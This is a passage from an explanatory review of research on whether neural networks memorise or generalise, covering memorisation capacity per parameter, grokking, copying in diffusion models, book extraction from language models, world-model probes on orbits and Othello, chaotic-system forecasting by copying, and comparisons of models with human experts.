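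Morris and colleagues trained transformers with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. Each network memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and they took the highest value as the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 sequences. Capacity rose in proportion to size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

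These networks stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so networks hardly use the extra bits for memory. Both figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss parameter values that would store more. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using a different method.

### When the data outgrow the network

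Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with text from the web, which has patterns a network can learn. They removed every duplicate and trained networks of various sizes on growing amounts of it. A network mostly memorised a data set that fitted within its capacity. Its loss on new text rose as the data approached capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room for every example has to use the same parameters for what several examples have in common, which produces generalisation. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they did not test it separately.

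They also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks produced the rest exactly. Networks trained on very small sets did so for every training passage. Those trained on the largest sets did so no more often for training passages than for passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict, such as stock phrases.

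At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has a capacity of about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text came to about 15 trillion tokens, or 520 for every bit of capacity. If general knowledge of language made the text so predictable that storing it exactly took only two bits per token, the whole capacity would hold about 14 billion tokens, roughly one in a thousand of those in the training text. In practice there is less room, because the general knowledge has to fit into the same parameters.

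So this model cannot be a lookup table for its training data, and it must rely on something other than memorisation for whatever it does well across most of that text. The model is 400 times larger than the largest network in the random-data experiments, so this is a long extrapolation. But capacity per parameter would have to be hundreds of times higher to change the conclusion, and a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits.

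Morris and colleagues tested part of their account on larger networks. They used the networks' loss to guess whether a passage had been in the training data, which is easier when a network has memorised more. They derived a formula from the small networks for how good these guesses should be, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and checked it on networks with about 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Its predictions of 55 and 95 were right to within three points, but where it predicted 75, the actual scores were 66 and 71. For the amounts of text that current language models train on, the formula predicts that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance.

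### Why a network with room to memorise may not do so

Song and Ye found that a network learning modular division does not always memorise its training data, even when the data fit. In modular division, the answer to *a*/*b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible questions for a given clock size, always a prime number, and tested them on the other half.

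With a clock of 107 hours, the training half contains 5,671 questions, and memorising the answers takes about 38,000 bits. By Song and Ye's estimate of capacity, a network with 49,000 parameters can store that much. Yet with 137,000 parameters, at least one of ten training runs still got new questions right as early as the training questions. Generalisation lagged behind in all ten runs only at about 145,000 parameters, and in one of them the lag was a single epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. Song and Ye count any such lag as grokking, which is a much weaker condition than the long delays that made grokking famous.

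They explain the gap as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorising, they measured how many epochs a network needed to fit random answers with the same number of bits. To time generalising, they measured how many epochs it needed to get 99% of new division questions right. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more at first. According to the formulas they fitted, doubling a network from five to ten times the capacity it needs cuts the memorising time from about 65 epochs to 14, while the generalising time falls by only a little more than half. Grokking should begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

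Across ten clock sizes, this predicted almost perfectly which tasks would need larger networks before grokking appeared. But the predicted size was typically about 48% too high, and the error changed with the training settings. The generalising time and the lag also come from the same training runs, so the test is not fully independent.

A larger clock means more training questions. According to the formulas, these take longer to memorise but slightly less time to generalise from, so beyond a clock of about 168 hours, memorising should no longer consistently come first at any network size. When Song and Ye tried larger clocks, they still found five cases of consistent grokking between 173 and 191 hours, but none at 193, 197 or 199. At 199 hours there are about 20,000 training questions, and some of the networks could have stored all the answers many times over. In this task, at least, enough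 data can make a network generalise first even when it has ample room to memorise everything.

Song and Ye's capacity estimate is 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. An earlier version of their paper gave 2.16. They do not explain the difference, but several features of their training probably lowered the number. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network's internal activity during training, and both make memorising harder. They stopped training when the loss had not improved for 100 epochs. They also scored only one answer per example, while Morris and colleagues scored all 64 tokens, and their capacity tests used tiny networks of 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the training method as well as the network, so 3.6 is not a constant of transformers. At 0.785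 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could memorise one bit for every 2,400 tokens.

### Image generators learn first and copy later

Diffusion models make images by removing noise. During training, the network is given images with added noise and has to predict that noise. If it did this perfectly, removing the noise would always lead back to one of the training images. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore have memorised those images and could only copy them. Since real image generators produce new pictures, something must stop training from reaching that point.

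In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that whether a network memorises depends mostly on how long it is trained. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after reducing them to grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. At various points during training, they generated 10,000 new images. They judged quality by comparing the statistics of these images with those of real faces kept out of training. They counted an image as a copy if its closest training image was less than a third as far away as the second closest.

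The network began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many images it was learning from. It began to copy its training images after about 300 steps per image. For 1,024 images, that is about 300,000 steps, which leaves a long period when the faces are both good and new. For 32,768 images, it is nearly 10 million steps. By this rule, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start to copy before it produced good faces.

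Larger training sets delay copying, and not only because the network sees each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The time before copying still grew in proportion to the size of the set.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first. What all faces have in common corresponds to a smooth function, while reproducing particular faces requires a function that changes sharply around each one. As the training set grows, the sharp changes take longer to learn but the smooth part does not. The team derived the same two timescales mathematically for a much simpler network trained on artificial data. They also varied the size of the face network from 1 to 16 million parameters. Larger networks reached both stages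 sooner, by about the same factor, so the ratio between the two times stayed about the same.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional delay in networks with about half a billion parameters, trained on small colour photographs, and in diffusion models that generate text. They also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and had both generate images from the same noise. Until they began copying their training images, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Their outputs then drifted apart, each towards its own training set. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network can learn the process behind its data, because two networks trained on different examples have little else in common to learn.

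A network may still start to copy before it has learned everything it could. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on strings made by a layered set of random rules, like the hierarchies described earlier. With a moderate number of examples, the model learned only the lowest levels of the rules before it began to memorise, but with more examples it learned all the levels first. So when data has deep structure, stopping training before the first copies appear can leave a network that has learned only part of that structure.

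In 2026 Marion and Wu checked these findings on small colour photographs, with training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. They confirmed that the time before copying grows in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks began to copy sooner, but produced better images before they did. A simple ratio of network size to data cannot explain this, because more data delays copying and a larger network brings it forward, yet both improve the images. Marion and Wu also saw image quality improve, worsen and improve again during training, which they had not predicted and cannot explain.

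They consider it largely settled why image generators in practical use rarely copy: the training sets are so large that training ends long before copying would begin. If the factor of 300 steps per image applied to a billion images, copying would take 300 billion steps. They think the more important open question is what the networks learn before then.

Diffusion models generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of the order in grokking. The likely reason is that the two kinds of training differ in which solutions minimise the loss. In modular arithmetic, the memorised answers and the general method both fit the training data perfectly, and weight decay then favours the method. In a diffusion model, only copying the training data gives the lowest loss, so the model drifts towards copying if training goes on long enough.

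### Passages that models store word for word

Large models can recite books even though they have so little room per token. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial language models. From one, they recovered at least 94% of the text of two copyrighted books and two older ones, nearly word for word. Cooper and colleagues had already extracted whole books from Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters anyone can download.

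Such cases are exceptions even in these experiments. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts yielded 10% of the text or less. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, so the share for an average book is probably lower. But the attempts understate what the models have stored, because a model may have memorised text that a particular method fails to extract.

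Searching for exact matches also misses some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts passages that differ from the original by a few small edits. For some passages, the model had almost no chance of producing the exact text but a more than 80% chance of producing a version with at most five edits. Larger models copied more. The amount also varied greatly between books, with the models having memorised much of *The Great Gatsby* but hardly any of *Orlando*.

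All of this is consistent with the capacity estimate, which is an average. At two bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 200,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Such a model could store thousands of novels, but not the whole web. Popular books are also likely to appear many times in the training data, in full or in quotations, and each repetition makes the model more likely to memorise them. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates, so their finding that the networks recited training text no better than new text does not apply to such books.

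General knowledge is unlikely to explain the correct completions here either. A model can calculate the digits of 2^100 without having memorised them, but no knowledge of English would let it work out a whole novel. A large language model can therefore generalise across most of its data and still memorise parts of it thoroughly.

### What held-out accuracy misses

A test on held-back data does not measure how much a network has memorised. A language model that predicts new text well may or may not be able to recite a novel it was trained on. To find out, someone has to test it on its training data, which outsiders often cannot see.

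The usual scores for image generators can fail completely to detect copying. Marion and Wu compared generated images with the training images and with held-back images, using standard measures of how similar two collections are. The two comparisons gave nearly the same result throughout training, even as the network went from producing new images to producing copies. A collection of copied photographs resembles a collection of new ones from the same source, so a network that copies can get a good score. The loss on held-back images did reveal the change, but it is a poor guide to how good the generated images look.

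Memorising helps less with forecasting, because the test compares each prediction with what happened, and an old weather map will seldom match tomorrow's weather. It can still help if the test cases are too similar to the training data. Even in an already deduplicated web collection, Morris and colleagues found that 1 to 2% of passages became identical when cut to 64 tokens. Genomes of relatives, closely related proteins and weather maps from consecutive hours pose the same problem if they are split between the training and test data.

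The result also depends on when the network is tested. A network that fails on new cases may be about to grok, and an image generator that produces new faces may start copying after another million training steps. Even a network that passes at every stage, on cases unlike any it has memorised, may be using an approximation that holds only within the range of the data, rather than the law that produced them.

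## Experiments on whether accurate predictors find the rule

Researchers have trained networks on planetary orbits, board games and small chaotic systems, whose rules they know exactly, to test whether a network that predicts well has found the rule behind its data. Most of these networks predicted well without finding the rule, but fairly small changes in design could change the result.

### A network trained on orbits

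Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Only the star's gravity acted on the planets, so each moved in an exact ellipse. The researchers arranged the bodies' positions, recorded at intervals of a week or six months, in one long sequence and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide.

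The network predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the average, was above 0.9999. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time, using its own earlier predictions as input.

### The inductive bias probe

In Newton's theory, the next position follows from the state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A network that used the state should easily learn other things that depend on it. Vafa and colleagues based a test on this idea and called it the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations when many fit the data.

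For the orbits, the researchers chose a simple function of the state and calculated its value at one point in each of 100 orbits. They fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on these values, and had it predict the function's value for other orbits. They did this 100 times with different functions, each time starting from a new copy of the original network.

Many functions fit 100 values, so the probe measures which points the copies make similar predictions for, not whether each prediction is right. If two points have nearly the same state, a simple function of the state has nearly the same value at both, and a copy that relies on the state will predict nearly the same value for both. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a simple model that received the state directly. The orbit network did badly, as its copies often made similar predictions for very different states and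 different predictions for very similar ones.

### Five samples and five laws

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. Those labels were enough to make good predictions, since a method that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well with them.

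In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The right formula is Newton's law, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The program returned Newton's law every time for a model that received the true state.

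When predictions have little to do with masses and distances, symbolic regression fits accidental patterns that change from sample to sample, so these five laws are not evidence that the network contains them. A network that applied one consistent law, even a wrong one, would probably have produced the same formula each time.

The orbits may also have contained too little information. A planet a thousand times lighter than its star follows practically the same path whatever its mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from the path alone. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues added two true force values from every test system to the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths do depend on both masses. It failed in much the same way, and the formula for its predictions was *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*.

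### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. At the start of training, a network has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When they used a linear formula to read the coordinates from the trained network's token representations, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Unless the network stores positions in a form that a linear formula misses, it cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on distance.

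They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which caused small errors to accumulate as a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks robust to such errors, and they then predicted better than networks that used tokens. But these networks still represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

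This changed when the researchers limited how many past positions a network could use. They again used linear formulas, this time to read off the force on the planet and the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Anyone who knows the force can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose the star is at (0, 0), the planet is at (1, 0), and one time step earlier the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement and reach (1.0199, 0.1987). With the time step and star used in the experiment, gravity at this distance pulls the planet 0.04 towards the star in one step, so the prediction is (0.9799, 0.1987). The planet's orbit is circular, and its true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).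 A network given 100 positions can instead find the ellipse that runs through them and continue along it.

Both methods predict well because Newton's law implies the ellipses, so testing them on more orbits of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Their predictions would differ if a second star came close. The path would no longer be an ellipse, so the fitted curve would no longer predict it, whereas the force method would only need the second star's pull added to the first. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their network was trained only on orbits around one star of fixed mass in a fixed place, so it would need more training before it could handle two.

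The high score for the force also needs some caution. The planet's acceleration is roughly its next position, minus twice its current one, plus its previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. A linear formula can therefore recover the components of the force from a network that holds the current and previous positions and predicts the next one very accurately. This does not explain why the total strength of the force was also easy to read, since that is not a weighted sum of positions. Even so, being able to read a quantity from the network does not prove that the network uses it.

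Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know this, and if they picked the most accurate network, they would choose the one that fits ellipses, because the networks with longer contexts predicted better. Small errors in two positions give a poor estimate of a planet's speed, but over 100 positions they largely cancel out.

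### The board inside Othello-GPT

Much of the interest in whether predictors learn a world model (an internal representation of the state and rules behind the data) goes back to an experiment with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and discs change colour when they are trapped between two of the opponent's. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has 25 million parameters and that over 99% of its moves are legal.

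Li and colleagues then trained probes, small additional networks that predict the contents of each square from the main network's activity. The probes recovered the full board. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in the probe result, since a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself instead of finding it in the network. Nanda and colleagues removed this doubt by showing that a linear formula is enough, provided it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

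Several groups have since repeated and extended the work. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of various designs on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer of Othello-GPT changes its moves, but editing several works better, probably because the network builds the board and uses it over many layers. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned games with several sets of rules. An edit that flipped a disc under one set worked nearly as well under another, even where the two representations of the board were only moderately similar.

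Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result with their own probe. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled sequences of moves. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same transformer without training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other network designs, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

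One reason is that a network can predict legal moves without the complete board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong, but its board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for the training task, so training does little to make the network distinguish them. Using the probe, Vafa and colleagues confirmed that the networks treated such boards as more alike than other pairs.

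These findings are compatible. The edits show that a network contains information about the board and uses it to choose moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it relies on the board when it learns something new. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks, such as working out which colour had more discs on the board.

In an even simpler test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the movements of an object along a line with two to five positions. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. Yet scores on the inductive bias probe fell as the number of positions rose, and the transformer did worse than the other designs. If networks have trouble tracking five states, accurate predictions for a system with millions of variables are poor evidence that a network tracks its state.

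### Forecasting chaos by copying

An approximation that works for orbits may fail quickly in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, tested Chronos on 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables each. Chronos is a transformer trained on about 100 billion observations from 42 datasets, none of which came from chaotic systems. It received 512 past values of one variable and had to predict the next 300, or about ten Lyapunov times, without further training.

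The larger versions of Chronos forecast well for up to about one Lyapunov time. They did better than every network the researchers trained on the same 512 values except NBEATS. When the forecasts went wrong, they still moved through roughly the right range of values. The comparison somewhat favored Chronos, because some of the rival methods can forecast much further ahead with more training data. Starting the history at a different point could also make a good Chronos forecast much worse.

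Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos did best when the last 30 values closely resembled an earlier stretch of the history. Its success therefore seemed to come largely from repeating what had happened before, which they called context parroting. In a follow-up, Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, wrote this strategy as a short program with no training at all. Suppose the history is 1, 4, 8, 5, 2, 3, 7, 6, 1, 5 and the program matches two values at a time:

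1. Take the last two values, which are 1 and 5.
2. Measure how far they are from every earlier pair, leaving out the most recent pairs.
3. Pick the closest pair, which is 1 and 4 at the start.
4. Copy what came after it as the forecast: 8, 5, 2, 3 and so on.
5. On reaching the end of the history, start again from the 8.

On the same 135 systems, this program beat Chronos and five other pre-trained models at forecasting the next values and at reproducing the long-run range of values. It used about a millionth of Chronos's computation. Several of the other models soon drifted towards the average and stayed there. Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system if it can't beat copying.

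The copying program was not the most accurate in every test. Chronos did better when the history was short, partly because it can continue a trend that has no earlier match. In a simulation of turbulent flow, two pre-trained models had smaller average errors, but the differences were small compared with the variation between forecasts. On heart recordings, which program did best depended on the error measure. On measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, copying had the smallest error by either measure.

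### How much history copying needs

Copying improves with a longer history because the best match gets closer. A chaotic system keeps returning to a limited set of states, called its attractor. If the attractor is a surface and the history contains *L* states, the distance from the current state to the nearest past state is typically proportional to 1/√*L*. In general, the distance shrinks as *L*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the attractor's fractal dimension. The dimension need not be a whole number, because attractors often have fine structure at every scale. Zhang and Gilpin estimated it by counting how many pairs of states lie within a given distance of each other, which grows as the distance to the power *d*.

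The average error of the next forecast is proportional to the distance of the match, so it should shrink at the same rate. When Zhang and Gilpin compared the rates at which the error shrank with 1/*d*, the two had a correlation of about 0.85. To halve the error, the history must therefore become about 2^*d* times as long:

| Fractal dimension of the attractor | History needed to halve the error |
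|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as long |
| 10 | about 1,000 times as long |
| 30 | about a billion times as long |
| 100 | about 10^30 times as long |

This is the curse of dimensionality again, except that the exponent depends on the states the system visits, not on how many variables it has. A system with a million variables could be easy to copy if the variables mostly moved together. That may be why copying worked well on the electronic circuits.

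Other researchers had found that language models forecast such systems better when given a longer history, and that the error falls as a power of the history's length. According to the formula, the copying program's error falls in the same way, though the program models nothing. This kind of improvement is therefore not evidence that a network has found the rule.

### Models that do better than copying

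Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) prove in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* that copying always ends in a repeating cycle, which is not chaotic. They then remove this limit with a small change. They simplify DynaMix, one of the models that copying had outperformed, from about 10,000 parameters to two, or one in the simplest version, and call the result DynaBase.

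The simplest version predicts *c*′ + *α*(*z* − *c*), where *z* is the current state, *c* is the most similar past state and *c*′ is the state that followed *c*. Suppose the current value is 5.1 and the closest past value was 5.0, which was followed by 5.6. With *α* = 0, the program copies the past and forecasts 5.6. With *α* = 1, it keeps the gap of 0.1 between the current value and its match, and forecasts 5.7. If *α* is slightly above 1, the gap grows a little at each step, much as errors grow in a chaotic system. The program looks for a new closest match at every step, so it can switch from one part of the history to another.

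DynaBase generally forecast 54 chaotic systems better than copying, Chronos, DynaMix and three kinds of model trained separately on each system. A version with *α* fixed at 1.006 for every system was about as good as the separately trained models. DynaBase looks up the past at every step and contains no equation for the system it forecasts, so a program can beat copying without finding the rule.

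The best *α* depended on the training goal. When Hemmer and colleagues chose it to minimise the error one step ahead, it was mostly below 1, and the forecasts were not chaotic. When they chose it to match the long-run distribution of states, it was about 1.01. The rate at which errors grew in the model then correlated with the true rate at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 for one-step training. The best next-step predictor therefore missed the property that makes these systems chaotic. A model with two parameters has to compromise in ways that a large network might not, but the networks in the orbit experiments had a similar problem.

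Zhang and Gilpin had suggested testing forecasters on tasks that cannot be done by copying, such as inferring a hidden parameter. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, report a success of this kind. Before each forecast, their models repeatedly correct a small internal forecaster to fit the given history. The researchers trained the models on easier versions of a system and tested them on harder ones.

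In one experiment, a substance spread out while a flow carried it along. The internal forecaster had only 17 adjustable numbers. Lai and colleagues used the fitted values of these numbers to calculate the ratio of carrying to spreading, and the result approached the true ratio even for flows outside the training range. In another experiment, a model forecast a driven oscillator with a stronger driving force than in training. After one round of correction, its forecast stayed in one region, but after 32 rounds it covered the whole chaotic attractor.

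This comes closer to finding a rule, because the ratio is a property of the flow rather than part of its past. However, each model learned from a single family of systems. A forecaster with 17 numbers can succeed only if its design already suits the equation, so people supplied the form of the rule and the model filled in the values.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Noise Titration* (2026) reports that on chaotic systems, a trained model called FERN had errors ten to a hundred times smaller than pre-trained models did. The pre-trained models became even less accurate when a system's parameters drifted, because its past behavior was then a poor guide to its future. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), a transformer with only two layers, trained to forecast one system, could also forecast a different one without retraining, apparently by using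 information about the new system's whole attractor.

Models still have difficulty forecasting a change that does not appear in the past data. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two pre-trained models on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda, which had learned from many chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles but failed in the long run. The newer Chronos-2 also failed in the long run, and neither model could predict the collapse.

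### What small systems leave open

The orbit network was trained only on orbits, whereas large language models are also trained on physics textbooks. They might therefore do better on the same tests, but a model that gave the right law of gravity could be repeating it from its training data, in which case its success would be no evidence that prediction can uncover a law nobody has written down. It is also hard to generalise from a failure, which may be due to a detail such as the use of tokens. To find out whether size helps, researchers would have to train a very large network on data that never states the rule.

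Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe can only compare a network with a world model the researcher specifies. Researchers can check a weather model against known physics, or a protein model against known structures. But a network might have captured something true that nobody has thought to look for, and it would then fail the probe despite what it had learned.

Simulated systems are also simpler than natural ones in ways that favour shortcuts. Their attractors have few dimensions, so a short history contains close matches to almost any state. No realistic record is long enough to provide such matches for a system with 30 or more dimensions, so a network that forecasts such a system well cannot be copying whole states from the past. It might still copy region by region, or combine many rules of thumb that each hold in some conditions, but neither method would necessarily work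 in conditions the data do not cover.

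## Comparisons between models and people

Researchers could check a network against the known rule for orbits, but nobody knows the rule behind English text or the results of neuroscience experiments or elections. For these, they can give people and models the same questions and compare how often each is right. A model that does better may have read more than any person could, picked up cues in the questions that people overlook, or weighed the same evidence better. The last explanation would be the most interesting and is the hardest to establish.

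### Guessing the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on the task that language models are trained to do. In the first experiment, 60 people read random stretches of web text and guessed the next token, then saw the right token and guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, the average player was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

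Tokens put people at a disadvantage, because some are fragments of words and the players had not studied how the models' text is split. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names.

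Counting correct guesses doesn't measure how sure the guesser was. Perplexity is the usual measure that does. It equals 2^*L*, where *L* is the average of −log₂ *p* and *p* is the probability the guesser gave to the right token. If someone gives one right token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, *L* is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as having four equally likely tokens to choose from each time, so lower perplexity is better.

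People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the second experiment asked for comparisons. Each of 54 participants read a passage and saw two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by the small model GPT-2. They picked one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. Suppose only three words were possible, and a person judged the two wrong words to be half and a quarter as likely as the true one. The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1.75, so this person gives the true word a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%. Because there were 50,000 possible tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues sampled some likely alternatives and corrected for the sampling.

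By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The difference was much larger than the method's error when the researchers tested it on models with known perplexity. But perplexity penalizes overconfidence heavily, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. So part of the gap probably comes from people's clumsiness with probabilities, which did not matter in the first experiment.

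One objection is that the models were no better at inference and won because they had stored more facts. A model that has read about thousands of minor politicians can complete their surnames, but a person who has never heard of them cannot. The models were not simply reciting, since three of them did almost equally well on text from their training collection and text held back from it. Knowing names also helps with new text, so it isn't memorising in the sense used here, but it isn't reasoning either. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that web text sometimes requires more knowledge than a person may be able to remember, and suggest that rare names could explain part of the gap.

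The experiments cannot show how large that part is. A test on newly written stories about invented people and places would remove most of the advantage of stored facts. The closest cited study, by Goldstein and colleagues, used a podcast transcript. Fifty people combined were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Beating people at prediction is also weak evidence of comprehension. GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but wrote far less coherently. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely every continuation is, including which of two synonyms an unknown author preferred. This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

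### Picking the real result

Neuroscientists can often guess an experiment's result from its methods. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test of this ability, called BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, and neuroscientists changed the result in each one while leaving the background and methods alone, for example by swapping two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The test has 200 pairs, each with a real abstract and its altered version, and the task is to pick the real one.

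The 171 experts in the analysis, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Restricting the count to those who claimed the most expertise on each item raised this only to 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts' average. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity for both versions of each item and counted the less surprising version as its choice, rather than asking the model to pick one.

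Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence, which they measured for the models by the difference in perplexity, and found that more confident answers were more often right. They therefore describe both the models and the people as well calibrated, though the term usually has a stricter meaning, that forecasts made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time. Their result still helps a scientist tell which of a model's answers to trust more.

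The BrainBench team also checked whether the models had seen the answers. Models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. A model that has memorised a text should predict it much better than the results of a general compression program would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. In the best control, the team trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items and all preprints, and this model also beat the experts.

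Cues in the wording are harder to exclude. Someone who edits an abstract may leave a phrase that fits slightly less well than the original. Luo and colleagues knew about this risk. When they used GPT-4 to make another 100 pairs, they warned it at length against edits that the rest of the abstract would give away. Models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, and also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other papers in the same field. The models were therefore using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been inferring the result from the method or detecting a clash between the edit and its surroundings. Scientists also write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and tend to mention what will matter later.

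The models had read more than the experts. The neuroscience collection that Luo and colleagues used for further training contains 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take a person more than 20 years. The models and the experts also found different items hard. Item difficulty correlated at only about 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. So the models were probably using something the experts did not, perhaps knowledge the experts lacked or cues they missed, rather than doing the same thing better.

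### Reading neuroscience backwards

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) reversed every character in twenty years of neuroscience papers, so that "brain" became "niarb" and each paper began with its last letter. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the reversed text and three more on the normal text, then tested each model on BrainBench, with the text running in the direction the model had been trained on. The backward models did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. The smallest models roughly matched the human experts, and the largest beat them.

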